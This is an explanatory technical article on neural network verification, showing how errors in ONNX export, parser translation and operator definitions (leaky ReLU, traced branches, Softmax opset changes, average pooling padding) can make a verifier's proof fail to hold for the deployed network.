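# Model translation through ONNX and parsers in neural network verification

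## What a verifier proves, and about which copy of the network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained neural network behaves on whole ranges of inputs. Such proofs are useful to engineers who want to put a network into an aircraft or a car, because testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. The programs that attempt the proofs, called neural network verifiers, usually work on a translated copy of the network rather than on the network the engineers trained or the code the vehicle will run. Even a correct proof about the copy may not hold for the original.

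### What a network computes and what a property claims

A trained network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. It alternates weighted sums, whose weights come from training, with simple non-linear functions that act on each number separately. The most common of these functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

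ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, lists 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, the lowest of which decides the advisory. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software also specified how the networks should behave. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites one of their requirements, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. For a verifier, the intruder's position and motion become an interval for each of the five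 inputs, and the ban on that advisory becomes a constraint on the five outputs.

Here, a property consists of an input region X and an output condition Y. For any function u, P(u) is the statement that u(x) meets Y for every x in X. Robustness, the property that researchers study most in image classifiers, has this form. X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount, and Y requires the classifier to give each image the same label as the photograph.

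A verifier cannot test every input in such a region, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a layer computes 2x + 1. The result lies between −1 and 3, and after a ReLU between 0 and 3. Over many layers, the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones because simple interval arithmetic does not account for how the values depend on one another. If even the overly wide range meets the output condition, the proof is complete. If it does not, the verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces and try again on each. The best tools in the 2026 competition used much tighter bounds but combined them with splitting in the same way.

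A run ends in one of three verdicts:

- "Holds": the verifier claims a proof that every input in the region meets the condition.
- "Violated": the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition.
- "Unknown": the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, often because time ran out.

An "unknown" result gives no information about the network, and better engineering alone will not eliminate such results. The underlying decision problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the running time of every known method can explode as networks grow. Ladner and colleagues report a trial in which α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

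"Holds" also calls for some caution, because some tools report it without a proof. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, samples the network, estimates the range of its outputs from the samples, and answers "holds" if no violation falls inside the estimated range. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. From here on, "holds" means the verdict of a tool that attempts a proof.

### The file and the query

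Verifiers usually receive networks as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files, which store a network as a graph. Each node calls an operator, an elementary computation such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a ReLU, and the connections between nodes carry intermediate results. Fixed settings, such as the padding of a convolution, are attributes of the node, while the trained weights are constants stored in the graph. Operator definitions change, so every file also declares an opset, a numbered version of those definitions. ONNX's introductory guide gives the example of addition, which was revised in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14. A file with opset 15 therefore uses the definition from version 14, and a file with opset 12 uses the one from version 7. According to the ONNX specification, a model for inference represents a stateless function, so the same input should always give the same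 output unless the model contains random operators. The specification deliberately leaves open how software computes that function, and the definitions of individual operators are also incomplete in places.

The property comes separately, in a query language called VNN-LIB. A query names the network's inputs and outputs and lists constraints that describe a counterexample. If a verifier finds the constraints unsatisfiable, it has shown that the property holds.

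### Four functions under one name

People speak of "the network" as if there were one, but between training and deployment there are at least four versions of it, and each computes a function:

- f is the function that the trained model computes inside the training framework, for instance PyTorch.
- g is the function that the ONNX file describes. An exporter, the tool that converts the trained model, wrote this file, and other tools may have rewritten it since.
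- h is the function in the verifier's internal representation, meaning the layers, constraints or graph that the verifier actually analyses. The verifier's parser builds it from the file.
- d is the function that the deployed code computes.

The parser derives h, the verifier's internal representation, from the ONNX file g, and nobody deploys h. The deployed code d comes from a separate conversion of g, or directly from the training framework without an ONNX file. Parsing errors therefore don't affect the deployed code, and the proof doesn't reflect errors made in converting g to d.

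The verifier proves P(h), but the assessor, who has to judge whether the product is fit for service, needs P(d), and inferring P(d) from P(h) requires a separate argument. If h(x) = d(x) for every x in the region X, the two statements are equivalent. P(d) also follows if h and d differ by at most η everywhere in X and the verifier has proved the output condition for h with a margin of at least η. Both arguments require comparing h with d over the whole region, which an ordinary verification run does not do.

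Cordeiro and colleagues call a large part of this problem the implementation gap. They write f for the trained network and f* for its ONNX translation (g above). Verifiers prove properties of f*, and ONNX offers no translation back to f. Yet they write that in the majority of publications on neural network verification, the authors implicitly assume that a guarantee about f* extends to f. They give no count to support "majority", but the team includes developers of the verifiers PyRAT and NNV, so they are describing habits they share. Among the causes they list are that re-implementing a network in ONNX remains largely manual and unverified, and that tool developers have to write a separate module for almost every new type of layer, which is repetitive and error-prone.

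Their account treats the ONNX file as what the verifier analyses, which is close enough for many purposes but leaves out the parser. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the new version of the query language, gives a reason to distinguish g from h even when the parser makes no mistake. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, whereas ONNX networks run in floating-point arithmetic, with rounding at each step. In the paper's terms, such a verifier substitutes its own interpretation of the model for the one the format supplies. The paper's remedy is a query type that records the author's explicit permission for this substitution, which makes the difference visible but does not remove it.

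The same paper argues for keeping the query separate from the network so that people can verify the same files they deploy. This is an advantage over copying the network into the query by hand. Where the product executes the ONNX file directly, it also shortens the route from g to d, but it doesn't shorten the route from g to h. The query deliberately names no particular file, so that nobody has to rewrite it when a network is exported again. As a result, one can't tell from an unchanged query whether the network has changed.

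George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), two of whom belong to the α,β-CROWN team, raise the same concern in *TORCHLEAN*, a framework that uses a proof assistant to give execution and verification one shared definition of the network. They warn that a robustness certificate for a network with the wrong padding convention or attention mask is still a certificate, but for a computation nobody intended. Such errors are easy to miss because the inputs and outputs can keep the expected shapes and every tool can run to completion.

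### A leaky ReLU read as a ReLU

The consequences are easy to check in an invented example with a single neuron. The trained network is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope where the ReLU would return zero. Its slope is 0.1, so f(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 0.1x for x < 0. The ONNX file stores the slope as an attribute named alpha. The example on ONNX's *LeakyRelu* page also uses a slope of 0.1, and its inputs −1, 0 and 1 give −0.1, 0 and 1.

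Assume the exporter and the deployed code are both faithful, so f, g and d are the same function. The parser, however, treats the node as a plain ReLU and builds h(x) = max(0, x). The verifier then analyzes h without error.

Suppose the property to verify is that the output is at least 0 for every input in [−1, 1]. The property is true of h, and the verifier reports "holds". But f(−1) = −0.1, and every negative input in the region violates the property. This is a false proof, meaning a proof about h of a property that d does not have.

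Another property to check is that the output is at most −0.05 on [−1, −0.5]. The real network d satisfies it, since its outputs there range from −0.1 to −0.05. But h returns 0 on the whole interval, so the verifier reports "violated" and returns an input such as x = −0.7. This is a spurious counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property in h but not in d.

The same parser can also give right answers, as the last two rows below show.

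| Property | Deployed network d | Parser's version h | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output ≥ 0 on [−1, 1] | False | True | Holds | False proof |
| Output ≤ −0.05 on [−1, −0.5] | True | False | Violated | Spurious counterexample |
| Output ≤ 1 on [−1, 1] | True | True | Holds | Correct |
| Output ≥ 0.5 on [0, 1] | False | False | Violated | Correct |

A record of correct verdicts is weak evidence that a parser reads a network properly, because the properties checked so far may not have depended on any part the parser got wrong.

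The margin argument also applies here. On [−1, 1], h and d differ by at most 0.1, so a proof that h stays at or above 0 implies that the deployed network's output stays at or above −0.1. An assessor who knew the size of the discrepancy could still draw this weaker conclusion from the false proof.

A smaller error would be harder to notice. In ONNX, alpha defaults to 0.01 when the file sets no value. If a parser recognises the leaky ReLU but uses this default instead of the stored 0.1, the verifier correctly finds that the output can fall below 0, and its counterexample is genuine. But it again produces a false proof if the property is that the output is at least −0.05 on [−1, 1], because h never goes below −0.01 while d reaches −0.1.

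### Why the false proof is the more dangerous error

A "violated" verdict comes with an input that anyone can run. Given −0.7, the trained network returns −0.07, which satisfies the condition, so the reported violation is false. Cordeiro and colleagues note this advantage of counterexamples, and the competition organisers rely on it when they replay reported violations in ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. The check has to use the original or the deployed code, because the verifier's copy of the network would return 0 again and the violation would look real.

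Spurious counterexamples still do some harm. A team may retrain a network that had no fault, or give up on a property that it could have proved. But a counterexample that does not reproduce on the original network also reveals the translation error, and is a good reason to recheck every "holds" verdict obtained through the same parser.

A "holds" verdict comes with no such input to test. It covers every point in the region, without identifying −1 as the one to check. Running the verifier again produces the same answer, and a second verifier helps only if its parser does not make the same mistake. Some verifiers can produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check independently. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory certificates for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal of the competition. Certificates protect against errors in the verifier's reasoning,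 but if the checker starts from the parser's constraints, it will correctly accept a certificate that max(0, x) is never negative, even though the leaky ReLU in the original network returns −0.1 at −1.

Ordinary testing would quickly catch the mistake in the example, because half of the region violates the property. In a network with thousands of inputs, the violations may occupy only a tiny part of the region, and testing could miss them. For most hard questions nobody knows the right answer, and when no tool can find a violation, it is difficult to tell a sound "holds" from an unsound one. The α,β-CROWN team therefore built SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which some questions contain planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find.

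The competition's scoring has the same limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The 2026 table of incorrect results lists 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 1 for α,β-CROWN and 955 for Agate, a newcomer whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include bad or missing counterexamples as well as wrong proofs, so they don't measure how often tools produce false proofs. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample, or the "holds" verdict stands. So if every entrant read the leaky ReLU as a ReLU, each would earn 10 points for the false proof.

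## Exporting a trained network to ONNX

In the leaky ReLU example, the exporter was correct, so f and g were the same function and only the parser introduced an error. Real exporters introduce errors too, and a parser that reads their files correctly copies those errors into h. Sometimes the exporter works as documented but drops something the engineer expected it to preserve.

### Five stages from program to file

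*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical exporter into five stages, based on the exporters for the training frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | The model as it exists in the training framework | A graph of the framework's own operations |
| Node conversion | The framework's graph | A graph of ONNX operators |
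| Optimisation | The ONNX graph | A simpler ONNX graph that should compute the same function |
| Serialisation | The simplified graph and its weights | A file |
| Validation | The file, and sometimes the model it came from | A verdict on the file's syntax, and sometimes a comparison of outputs |

Loading is the difficult stage for PyTorch, because a PyTorch model is a Python program that builds its graph only while it runs. The exporter must extract a graph from that program, and anything the graph omits is unavailable to all later stages.

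Many framework operations don't have exactly one ONNX counterpart, which complicates node conversion. Jajal and colleagues give the example of a PyTorch model that takes the maximum of each row. torch.max returns each row's largest value and its position, and the exporter writes two ONNX operators, ReduceMax for the value and ArgMax for the position. For the row (2, 7, 5), ReduceMax returns 7 and ArgMax returns 1, since positions count from 0. Both operators have to work along the same axis. If a row has a tie, such as (7, 7, 5), ArgMax also has to pick the same position as PyTorch. An ONNX attribute controls that choice, and a wrong setting would produce a valid file that computes a slightly different function.

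Export can also change the form of the trained weights. Dupré's tutorial for PyTorch users, *Export a model with control flow to ONNX*, shows the exported graph of a tiny network with two linear layers. Each layer becomes a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. The first weight matrix has two rows and three columns in PyTorch but three rows and two columns in the file, because the exporter transposed it in advance. Its name also changes from mlp.0.weight to val_0. These changes don't alter the function, but they mean a reviewer can't confirm that the file contains the trained weights by comparing the two lists entry by entry. The metadata on each node can help. It describes the node's origin, including the PyTorch operation and, where available, the line of source code, according to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), the reference page for the current exporter.

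PyTorch has optimised exported graphs by default since version 2.7. The optimiser removes redundant nodes and folds constants, computing in advance any values that depend only on fixed numbers. Engineers often run further optimisers on the exported file.

Serialisation settings determine what the exported file contains. By default, PyTorch's export function saves the weights in a separate data file, which is required for networks above two gigabytes. A checksum of the ONNX file alone therefore doesn't show that the weights are unchanged. Other settings omit the weights altogether, or list them as inputs so that whoever runs the network can override them. In either case, the file alone does not determine the function g.

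Validation can mean checking the file's syntax or comparing the outputs of the original network f and the exported network g. The syntax check confirms that the file follows the ONNX specification, but a file could pass it with every weight wrong. Only the output comparison can show that g differs from f.

### Tracing and the frozen branch

According to PyTorch's older documentation, its older exporter, available since version 1.2, gets the graph by tracing. The engineer supplies an example input, and the exporter runs the model on it and records each operation on tensors (arrays of numbers). The recorded operations become the graph.

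An "if" statement in the model's Python code is not a tensor operation, so the recorder records only the operations in the branch that Python takes.

Suppose a model returns ReLU(x) if its inputs sum to more than 0, and −x otherwise. With a single input, this is the absolute value of x. An engineer exports the model with the example input 2. The sum is positive, so Python takes the first branch and the recorder logs a ReLU. The recorder may also log the sum and the comparison, but the output doesn't use them, so the optimiser deletes them. The file describes g(x) = ReLU(x). At x = −1, the original model returns 1 and the exported model returns 0.

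A colleague who exports the same model with the example input −2 gets a different network, which always returns −x.

| Input | Original model | File traced on a positive input | File traced on a negative input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (1, 0) | (−1, 3) |

The last row matters for verification because the exported file can satisfy a property that the original model violates. For example, the model could have two inputs, each between −3 and 3, and the property could be that neither output is ever negative. The file traced on a positive input contains only a ReLU, so it satisfies the property and a sound verifier will prove it. But the original model violates the property at (1, −3), where its first output is −1.

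Whether this is a false proof depends on what the product runs. If the deployed code comes directly from PyTorch, d behaves like f and the proof is false. If the product runs the ONNX file, d has the same frozen branch as g and the proof is correct for the product. In that case, the team can't rely on what it learned from testing the model in PyTorch, because it tested a different network from the one it deployed.

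Tracing keeps conditional behaviour that occurs inside tensor operations. A ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, and the recorded graph keeps this behaviour because it is part of the operator. The graph also keeps operations that compute both alternatives and select between them element by element. Tracing loses only the branching done in Python, outside the tensor operations. The tracer prints a warning when a tensor's value determines a Python branch, but it still writes a file, and the warning is easy to overlook in a long build log.

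With the older exporter, an engineer could also avoid the problem by first compiling the model's source code with torch.jit.script, which reads both branches instead of recording one run. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Onnx export with dynamo using torch.cond for dynamic models* reports that this kept the branch, judging by a picture of the exported graph. The same user got an error from the newer exporter.

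### What the current PyTorch exporter does with a branch

That error is intended. The newer exporter captures the model with a different component, torch.export, which by default uses stand-in tensors that have a shape and a data type but no values. Python can't check whether the sum of such a tensor is positive, so the exporter stops.

Dupré's tutorial gives an example in which a model branches on the sum of its inputs and the export fails with a message about a "data-dependent expression". To export the model, the engineer has to rewrite the branch with torch.cond, a function that takes the condition and both alternatives as arguments. The ONNX file then contains an If operator with one small graph for each alternative. If the ReLU example above were rewritten this way, it would give 1 at x = −1 in both PyTorch and the ONNX file.

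PyTorch introduced this behaviour gradually, so the exporter's version matters. According to PyTorch's *TorchDynamo-based ONNX Exporter*, the newer technology first appeared in version 2.1 as a separate function and became an option of the ordinary export function in version 2.5. Even with that option, the exporter could still use tracing. PyTorch's documentation from mid-2025 lists five methods the exporter tried for capturing a model, with tracing as the last resort, and describes tracing as the most unsound of the five.

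PyTorch 2.9, released in October 2025, made the newer exporter the default but left a fallback enabled that used the older exporter if the newer one failed. PyTorch's tutorial from that period warned that a graph exported this way might not represent the model's logic faithfully. Version 2.10, released in January 2026, disabled the fallback by default, which the release notes list as an incompatible change. Version 2.11 removed the fallback.

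| PyTorch version | What happens by default to a branch that depends on input values |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.8 | The tracing exporter freezes it |
| 2.9 | The newer exporter fails, then the tracing exporter freezes it |
| 2.10 | The export fails, unless the engineer switches the fallback on |
| 2.11 and later | The export fails |

Engineers can still explicitly select the older exporter in current versions of PyTorch. Updating PyTorch also doesn't change existing ONNX files, so a file exported in 2024 keeps its frozen branch until someone exports the model again. As a quick first check, an assessor can read the file's header, which records the name and version of the tool that produced it.

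The stricter exporter moves some of the risk to the person who rewrites the model, and the tutorial contains an example. The original code reads "if x.sum()", which Python treats as true for any nonzero sum, but the rewritten version tests whether the sum is greater than zero. Given −0.5, the original model doubles it to −1, while the rewritten model negates it to 0.5. The two graphs that Dupré prints show a "not equal" comparison before the rewrite and a "greater than" comparison after it. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in a real project the exporter would faithfully translate the altered model, and no tool would flag the change.

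PyTorch still fixes some branches on purpose during export, without raising an error. According to PyTorch's reference page, the export writes any argument that isn't a tensor into the file as a constant. If a model takes a true-or-false option that switches between two kinds of post-processing, the file will contain only the kind used in the example call. Input sizes also become fixed unless the engineer marks them as variable. This is reasonable for a tool that has to produce a fixed graph, but the engineer has to know which model settings were in force during the export.

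### Exporting in training mode

One such setting in every PyTorch model is whether the model is in training mode or evaluation mode. Two common kinds of layer behave differently depending on the mode.

Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. With a dropout rate of one half, the layer in training mode zeroes about half of the values and doubles the rest. In evaluation mode, it passes all values through unchanged. If the exported file contains the training version, the same input can produce different outputs, so g is no longer the deterministic function that a verifier needs.

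Batch normalisation rescales values to a standard range. In evaluation mode, it uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training. With a stored mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, an input of 3 becomes (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, ignoring the layer's learned scale and shift. In training mode, it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If the batch contains 3 and 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the 3 becomes −1. If the batch contains 3 and 1, the 3 becomes +1. Because the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, a property about single inputs has no clear meaning in training mode.

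In version 2.6, PyTorch deprecated the export option for choosing training or evaluation mode, and it now expects engineers to put the model into evaluation mode themselves before exporting. The function's signature still shows evaluation mode as the default, which could easily mislead someone. When Dupré's model went through the current exporter in training mode, the exporter warned that behaviour might differ during inference, recommended switching modes, and completed the export. His network has only linear layers outside its branch, so the mode made no difference. If the network had included batch normalisation, the mode could have changed every output.

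### What the built-in comparison checks

PyTorch can run the exported file in ONNX Runtime and compare the results with the original network's, but it doesn't do so by default. Jajal and colleagues surveyed 92 engineers. Of the 16 who described how they deal with ONNX problems, five said they ran the converted model to test it. The sample is small and the question was about fixing problems, so these answers can't show how many teams test routinely.

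PyTorch's *torch.onnx.verification* (2025) describes an optional check that compares the ONNX file's outputs with those of the exported program, which is the graph that torch.export captured in the loading stage. The check covers node conversion and optimisation. It can't detect a difference between the original model f and the captured graph, because it uses the captured graph as the reference.

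Several of the errors above fall into that gap. If the engineer rewrote a condition incorrectly, the captured graph and the file both contain the error. If the export turned an option into a constant, both contain the same constant. A batch normalisation layer in training mode can also match, because the capture fixed the wrong mode.

The older checker had a better reference, the original PyTorch model. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.onnx.verification*, in a copy from April 2025, describes its functions as tests of equivalence with that model. Version 2.9 removed the deprecated parts of the module, according to the release notes. The newer checker reports more detail, though. PyTorch's *_verification.py* lists the largest absolute and relative differences, histograms of both, and the expected and actual data types. It can also compare intermediate results inside the network, which helps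 locate an error, but an engineer has to request this because it takes longer.

The choice of inputs limits any such comparison. PyTorch's *torch.onnx.testing* (2025) documents a test function that reuses the example input from the export unless the engineer supplies another one. For the traced ReLU model, even a comparison with the original model would then miss the difference, because the trace was recorded at x = 2 and both the original and the file return 2 there. The difference appears only on an input that takes the other branch.

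An engineer can catch most differences between the original model and the exported ONNX file with a few lines of code that run both on the same inputs. The original should be in evaluation mode, and the inputs should reach every branch. This test doesn't establish how many inputs are enough.

### How often exports went wrong

Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 measured how conversion affected networks in practice. Their PyTorch results are now historical because they examined the older exporter, and the newer one captures models differently and uses different translation code. Node conversion is also still changing. The release notes for PyTorch 2.10 include revised translations for a normalisation layer and for attention with dropout, but PyTorch doesn't report failure rates for these changes, so they don't show how reliable the code is.

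Jajal and colleagues conducted the largest of the three studies. They randomly sampled 100 GitHub bug reports for each of two exporters, PyTorch's own and TensorFlow's tf2onnx, choosing only from reports that developers had closed with a fix. They then classified the bugs by location, symptom and cause.

Node conversion caused 148 of the 200 failures, or 74%. Optimisation caused 19, loading 11 and serialisation one. The most common symptom was a crash, which occurred in 112 cases. In another 65 cases, or 33%, the exporter produced what the study calls a wrong model, a file with valid syntax but incorrect meaning. Nearly half of these models came from problems with the data types of operators or tensors.

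The 33% is a share of reported bugs, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how likely a given export is to be wrong. It probably also understates the share of wrong models among all failures, because the study sampled only reported failures and a wrong output is easier to miss than a crash.

To better estimate how often conversion causes errors, the team converted 1,761 real models and 3,544 synthetic ones and compared their outputs before and after. The real models came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models, and each was available for both PyTorch and TensorFlow. The synthetic models were random networks of 15 to 100 nodes from a generator called NNSmith. The team ran each real model on the sample inputs that its owner provided, and each synthetic model on 100 random inputs. They counted a mismatch whenever any output number differed by 10⁻⁷ or more.

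Outputs differed between the original and exported versions of 20 of 1,605 real models, about 1%, and 320 of 3,544 synthetic ones, about 9%. The 9% figure understates the mismatch rate because it includes synthetic networks whose outputs could not be compared: 802 did not convert, and another 1,498 converted but would not load in ONNX Runtime. Among the remaining 1,244, the mismatch rate was 26%. Mismatches were much more common with tf2onnx, at 220 of 263 comparable networks (84%), than with PyTorch's exporter, at 100 of 981 (10%).

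How serious this is depends on the threshold, which is extremely strict. These networks compute in 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart between 1 and 2, so two outputs in that range count as a mismatch unless they are identical. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so some of the 320 mismatches may be ordinary rounding differences. The developers of NNSmith use a tolerance of 10⁻³, which is ten thousand times as large. Jajal and colleagues took their value from PyTorch's exporter and acknowledge that the field has no established tolerance.

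An earlier study gives some idea of how large harmless differences can be. In *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models*, Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) trained five well-known architectures in both PyTorch and Keras, a programming interface to TensorFlow, with ten training runs for each combination. After conversion to ONNX, the average output error was above 10⁻⁷ in five of the ten combinations and reached 2 × 10⁻⁶ for one image classifier. All five exceed Jajal's threshold, yet accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places and no test input received a different label. The converted networks were also about as vulnerable as the originals to adversarial inputs, which attackers modify slightly to change the label.

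However, Openja and colleagues measured averages over test data, and the margin argument needs the largest difference anywhere in the region. Their result makes it plausible that a correct export causes only tiny errors, but it can't replace a bound on that difference.

The strict threshold doesn't explain the gap between real and synthetic networks, since it applied to both. Jajal and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' structure. The mismatching and correct networks used almost the same set of operators, but often in different sequences. Of the 320 mismatching networks, 312 contained at least one sequence shared by several of them and absent from every correct network. The exporters' own test suites contained hardly any of the sequences found in mismatching networks. The team did not test the suspicious sequences separately, so their link to the mismatches remains a correlation,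 and with random networks some sequences will be unique to one group by chance.

Exporters probably work well on patterns their developers have seen and worse on unfamiliar ones. This is fairly reassuring for someone exporting a standard image classifier, but less so for someone exporting a safety-related network with an unusual custom layer or a hand-written post-processing step, which may resemble the synthetic networks more than the popular ones. The 1,761 real models also came from only 112 architectures, so the sample was narrower than its size suggests.

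A network may fail to convert even if another with the same architecture converted correctly. The sample contained about 300 versions of T5, a language model, with the same architecture but different weights. With tf2onnx, 183 of them converted correctly and the rest failed at various points, although none produced wrong outputs. The researchers could not find out why. A team that retrains its network should therefore check the new export from scratch, even if the previous one was fine.

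Exporters have to catch up with many new operator definitions after a large revision of ONNX, but Jajal and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1) between the number of operator changes in an opset release and the number of bug reports that followed. The timing is approximate because they assigned each report to the latest release before it, regardless of which version the user had. Still, their data contain no evidence that choosing an opset with few changes would make an export much safer.

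Longer chains of conversion had much worse results. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) converted three image classifiers between four frameworks, often with ONNX as an intermediate step. Of 36 conversions, 11 crashed and 15 produced a network that labelled some images differently from the original. In the worst case, every label changed. Because most conversions combined several tools, these figures do not measure the export to ONNX alone.

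In one of the less conspicuous failures, converting the InceptionV3 classifier from TensorFlow to TFLite, a lightweight framework for small devices, changed the labels of about 4% of the images. The converter had altered some weights by up to 0.01. Copying the original weights back into the converted network removed the differences on the affected images.

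## What ONNX operators mean and what the specification leaves open

Copying every weight correctly into an ONNX file isn't enough to determine the function g, because g also depends on what each operator computes. A node called Softmax describes a function only if every tool that reads the file uses the same definition of Softmax. Tools can differ because ONNX changed its definition, because a training framework and ONNX assume different default settings, or because ONNX's definition is vague. When the definition is vague, an exporter, a verifier and the deployment software can all follow the standard and still compute different things.

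### Which documents define the function

Several documents define ONNX. Schema files written for Protocol Buffers, a general-purpose format for structured data, define the syntax of a file, and ONNX's intermediate representation (IR) specification defines the meaning of a graph. IR here refers to ONNX's graph format, not the internal representation that a verifier builds. The schema files and the specification are both normative, meaning that software must follow them to count as an implementation of the standard. If a comment in a schema file conflicts with the specification, the specification takes precedence.

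The IR specification covers the graph as a whole. For example, a node's inputs are matched by position and its attributes by name, so swapping the two inputs of a subtraction changes the function, but reordering attributes doesn't. ONNX describes what the subtraction itself computes in separate operator pages.

ONNX defines some operators, called functions, as small graphs of simpler operators. Software may run these graphs directly or substitute its own faster code. Other operators, including convolution, average pooling and division, are primitive. The specification describes them in prose, sometimes with a formula, and gives examples. Every function ultimately expands into primitive operators, so the meaning of any network depends on these prose descriptions.

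An ONNX file declares the operator sets it uses, each by name and version. These can include sets that a company defined for its own use, whose operators the ONNX pages don't cover. ONNX has a machine-readable format for describing operator sets, but according to the specification, no known implementation processes such descriptions. In practice, developers read the pages and program each operator themselves.

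### What the checker and shape inference establish

The ONNX package includes a checker that compares a file with the specification. The rules for a valid graph mostly concern its form. A node may use only graph inputs, stored constants and the results of earlier nodes. No two outputs may share a name, and a node's inputs and attributes must match its operator's signature in number and type.

In its security assurance case, ONNX (2026) describes validation as a best-effort service and warns that a model that passes the checker may still contain nodes that break the specification. Loading a file doesn't run the checker, so a program has to call it explicitly. In March 2026, ONNX still listed "comprehensive model validation on load" among its safeguards, but the August version omits this claim. An assessor who relied on the earlier wording should find out whether anyone ran the checker.

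Shape inference is a separate tool that calculates the shape of each intermediate result from the input shapes and the operators' attributes. For example, a 3×3 filter that moves over a 5×5 image without padding produces a 3×3 result, so a different declared shape indicates an error. But shape inference can't detect that a ReLU has been replaced with a leaky ReLU, because both return a tensor of the shape they received. It also can't always calculate every shape, because a file must state how many dimensions the network's inputs and outputs have but may leave their sizes unspecified.

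Neither tool has access to the trained model f, so the traced file with the frozen branch would pass both.

### Softmax before and after opset 13

Softmax turns a group of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Many classifiers use it to convert their raw scores into something like probabilities. If the input has more than two dimensions, the definition must also specify which numbers form a group.

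According to ONNX's *Softmax* page, the operator in opset 11 first flattens its input into a table, then normalizes each row separately. The dimensions before the one given by the axis attribute form the rows, and the rest form the columns. The default axis is 1, counting from 0. Since opset 13, Softmax normalizes along a single axis without flattening, and the default is the last axis.

A tensor of zeros with the shape (1, 2, 2) shows the difference. It contains four numbers, and the exponential of each is 1. In opset 11, the default puts all four into one group, so each output is 1/4. In opset 13, each group contains two numbers, so each output is 1/2.

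| Input of zeros | Each output in opset 11 | Each output in opset 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (1, 2, 2), default axis | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shape (1, 2, 2), axis set to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shape (1, 2, 2), axis set to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape (1, 4), default axis | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Stating the axis explicitly removes the ambiguity only if it is the last axis. The bottom row shows the usual case for a classifier, with one vector of scores per image, where the two definitions agree. A parser that implements only one definition could therefore process ordinary classifiers correctly for years before anyone noticed the omission.

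Suppose such a parser applies the opset 13 definition to a file that declares opset 11. Each of the four inputs may vary between −0.1 and 0.1, and the property is that every output is at least 0.4. In the parser's version h, the outputs never fall below 0.45, so the verifier reports "holds". In the function g that the file describes, no output exceeds 0.29, so every input in the region violates the property. Changing only the file's declared opset from 11 to 13 would also turn g into h.

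In practice, the IR specification's stability rule protects only the combination of an operator's name and version. Softmax-11 keeps its meaning, and Softmax-13 is in effect a different operator with the same name. The rule's wording appears to forbid changes like this one, because it requires that the semantics of an operator published as stable not change in later versions of the operator set. *Update softmax family ops behavior to align with other frameworks* (daquexian, 2020) proposed the new definition to match PyTorch and TensorFlow. A reviewer pointed out that the changed default required a new version number, and the project merged the change that September.

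Since then, any software that reads both old and new files has needed both definitions. ONNX Runtime didn't have both in every component. The fix in onnxruntime's *[WebNN] Correct behavior of Softmax < opset 13* restores the flattening in the component that runs networks through WebNN, a programming interface for web browsers.

Other opset changes are easier to notice. Squeeze removes dimensions of size 1, and in opset 13 the list of dimensions to remove moved from an attribute to an input. OmarAzizi, in *[Fix][Relax][ONNX] Preserve ONNX Squeeze axes attribute for opset < 13*, reports that the importer of TVM, a compiler for neural networks, read the list only from the input, so it ignored the list in older files and removed every dimension of size 1. A tensor of shape (1, 3, 1, 5) that should have become (3, 1, 5) would become (3, 5), and a later operator that expected three dimensions would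 fail.

### Average pooling and the padded zero

Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean. At the edge, part of the window can lie outside the image, where padding supplies zeros. The mean then depends on whether those zeros are included in the number of values the sum is divided by.

If an average-pooling window covers two cells, a padded 0 and a real value of 4, the result is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 when the padding counts and 4 / 1 = 4 when it doesn't. ONNX's *AveragePool* page has a larger example with a 5×5 image and a 5×5 window. The window centred on the top left corner covers nine real cells that add up to 63, so the expected result is 63 / 9 = 7 without the padding and 63 / 25 = 2.52 with it.

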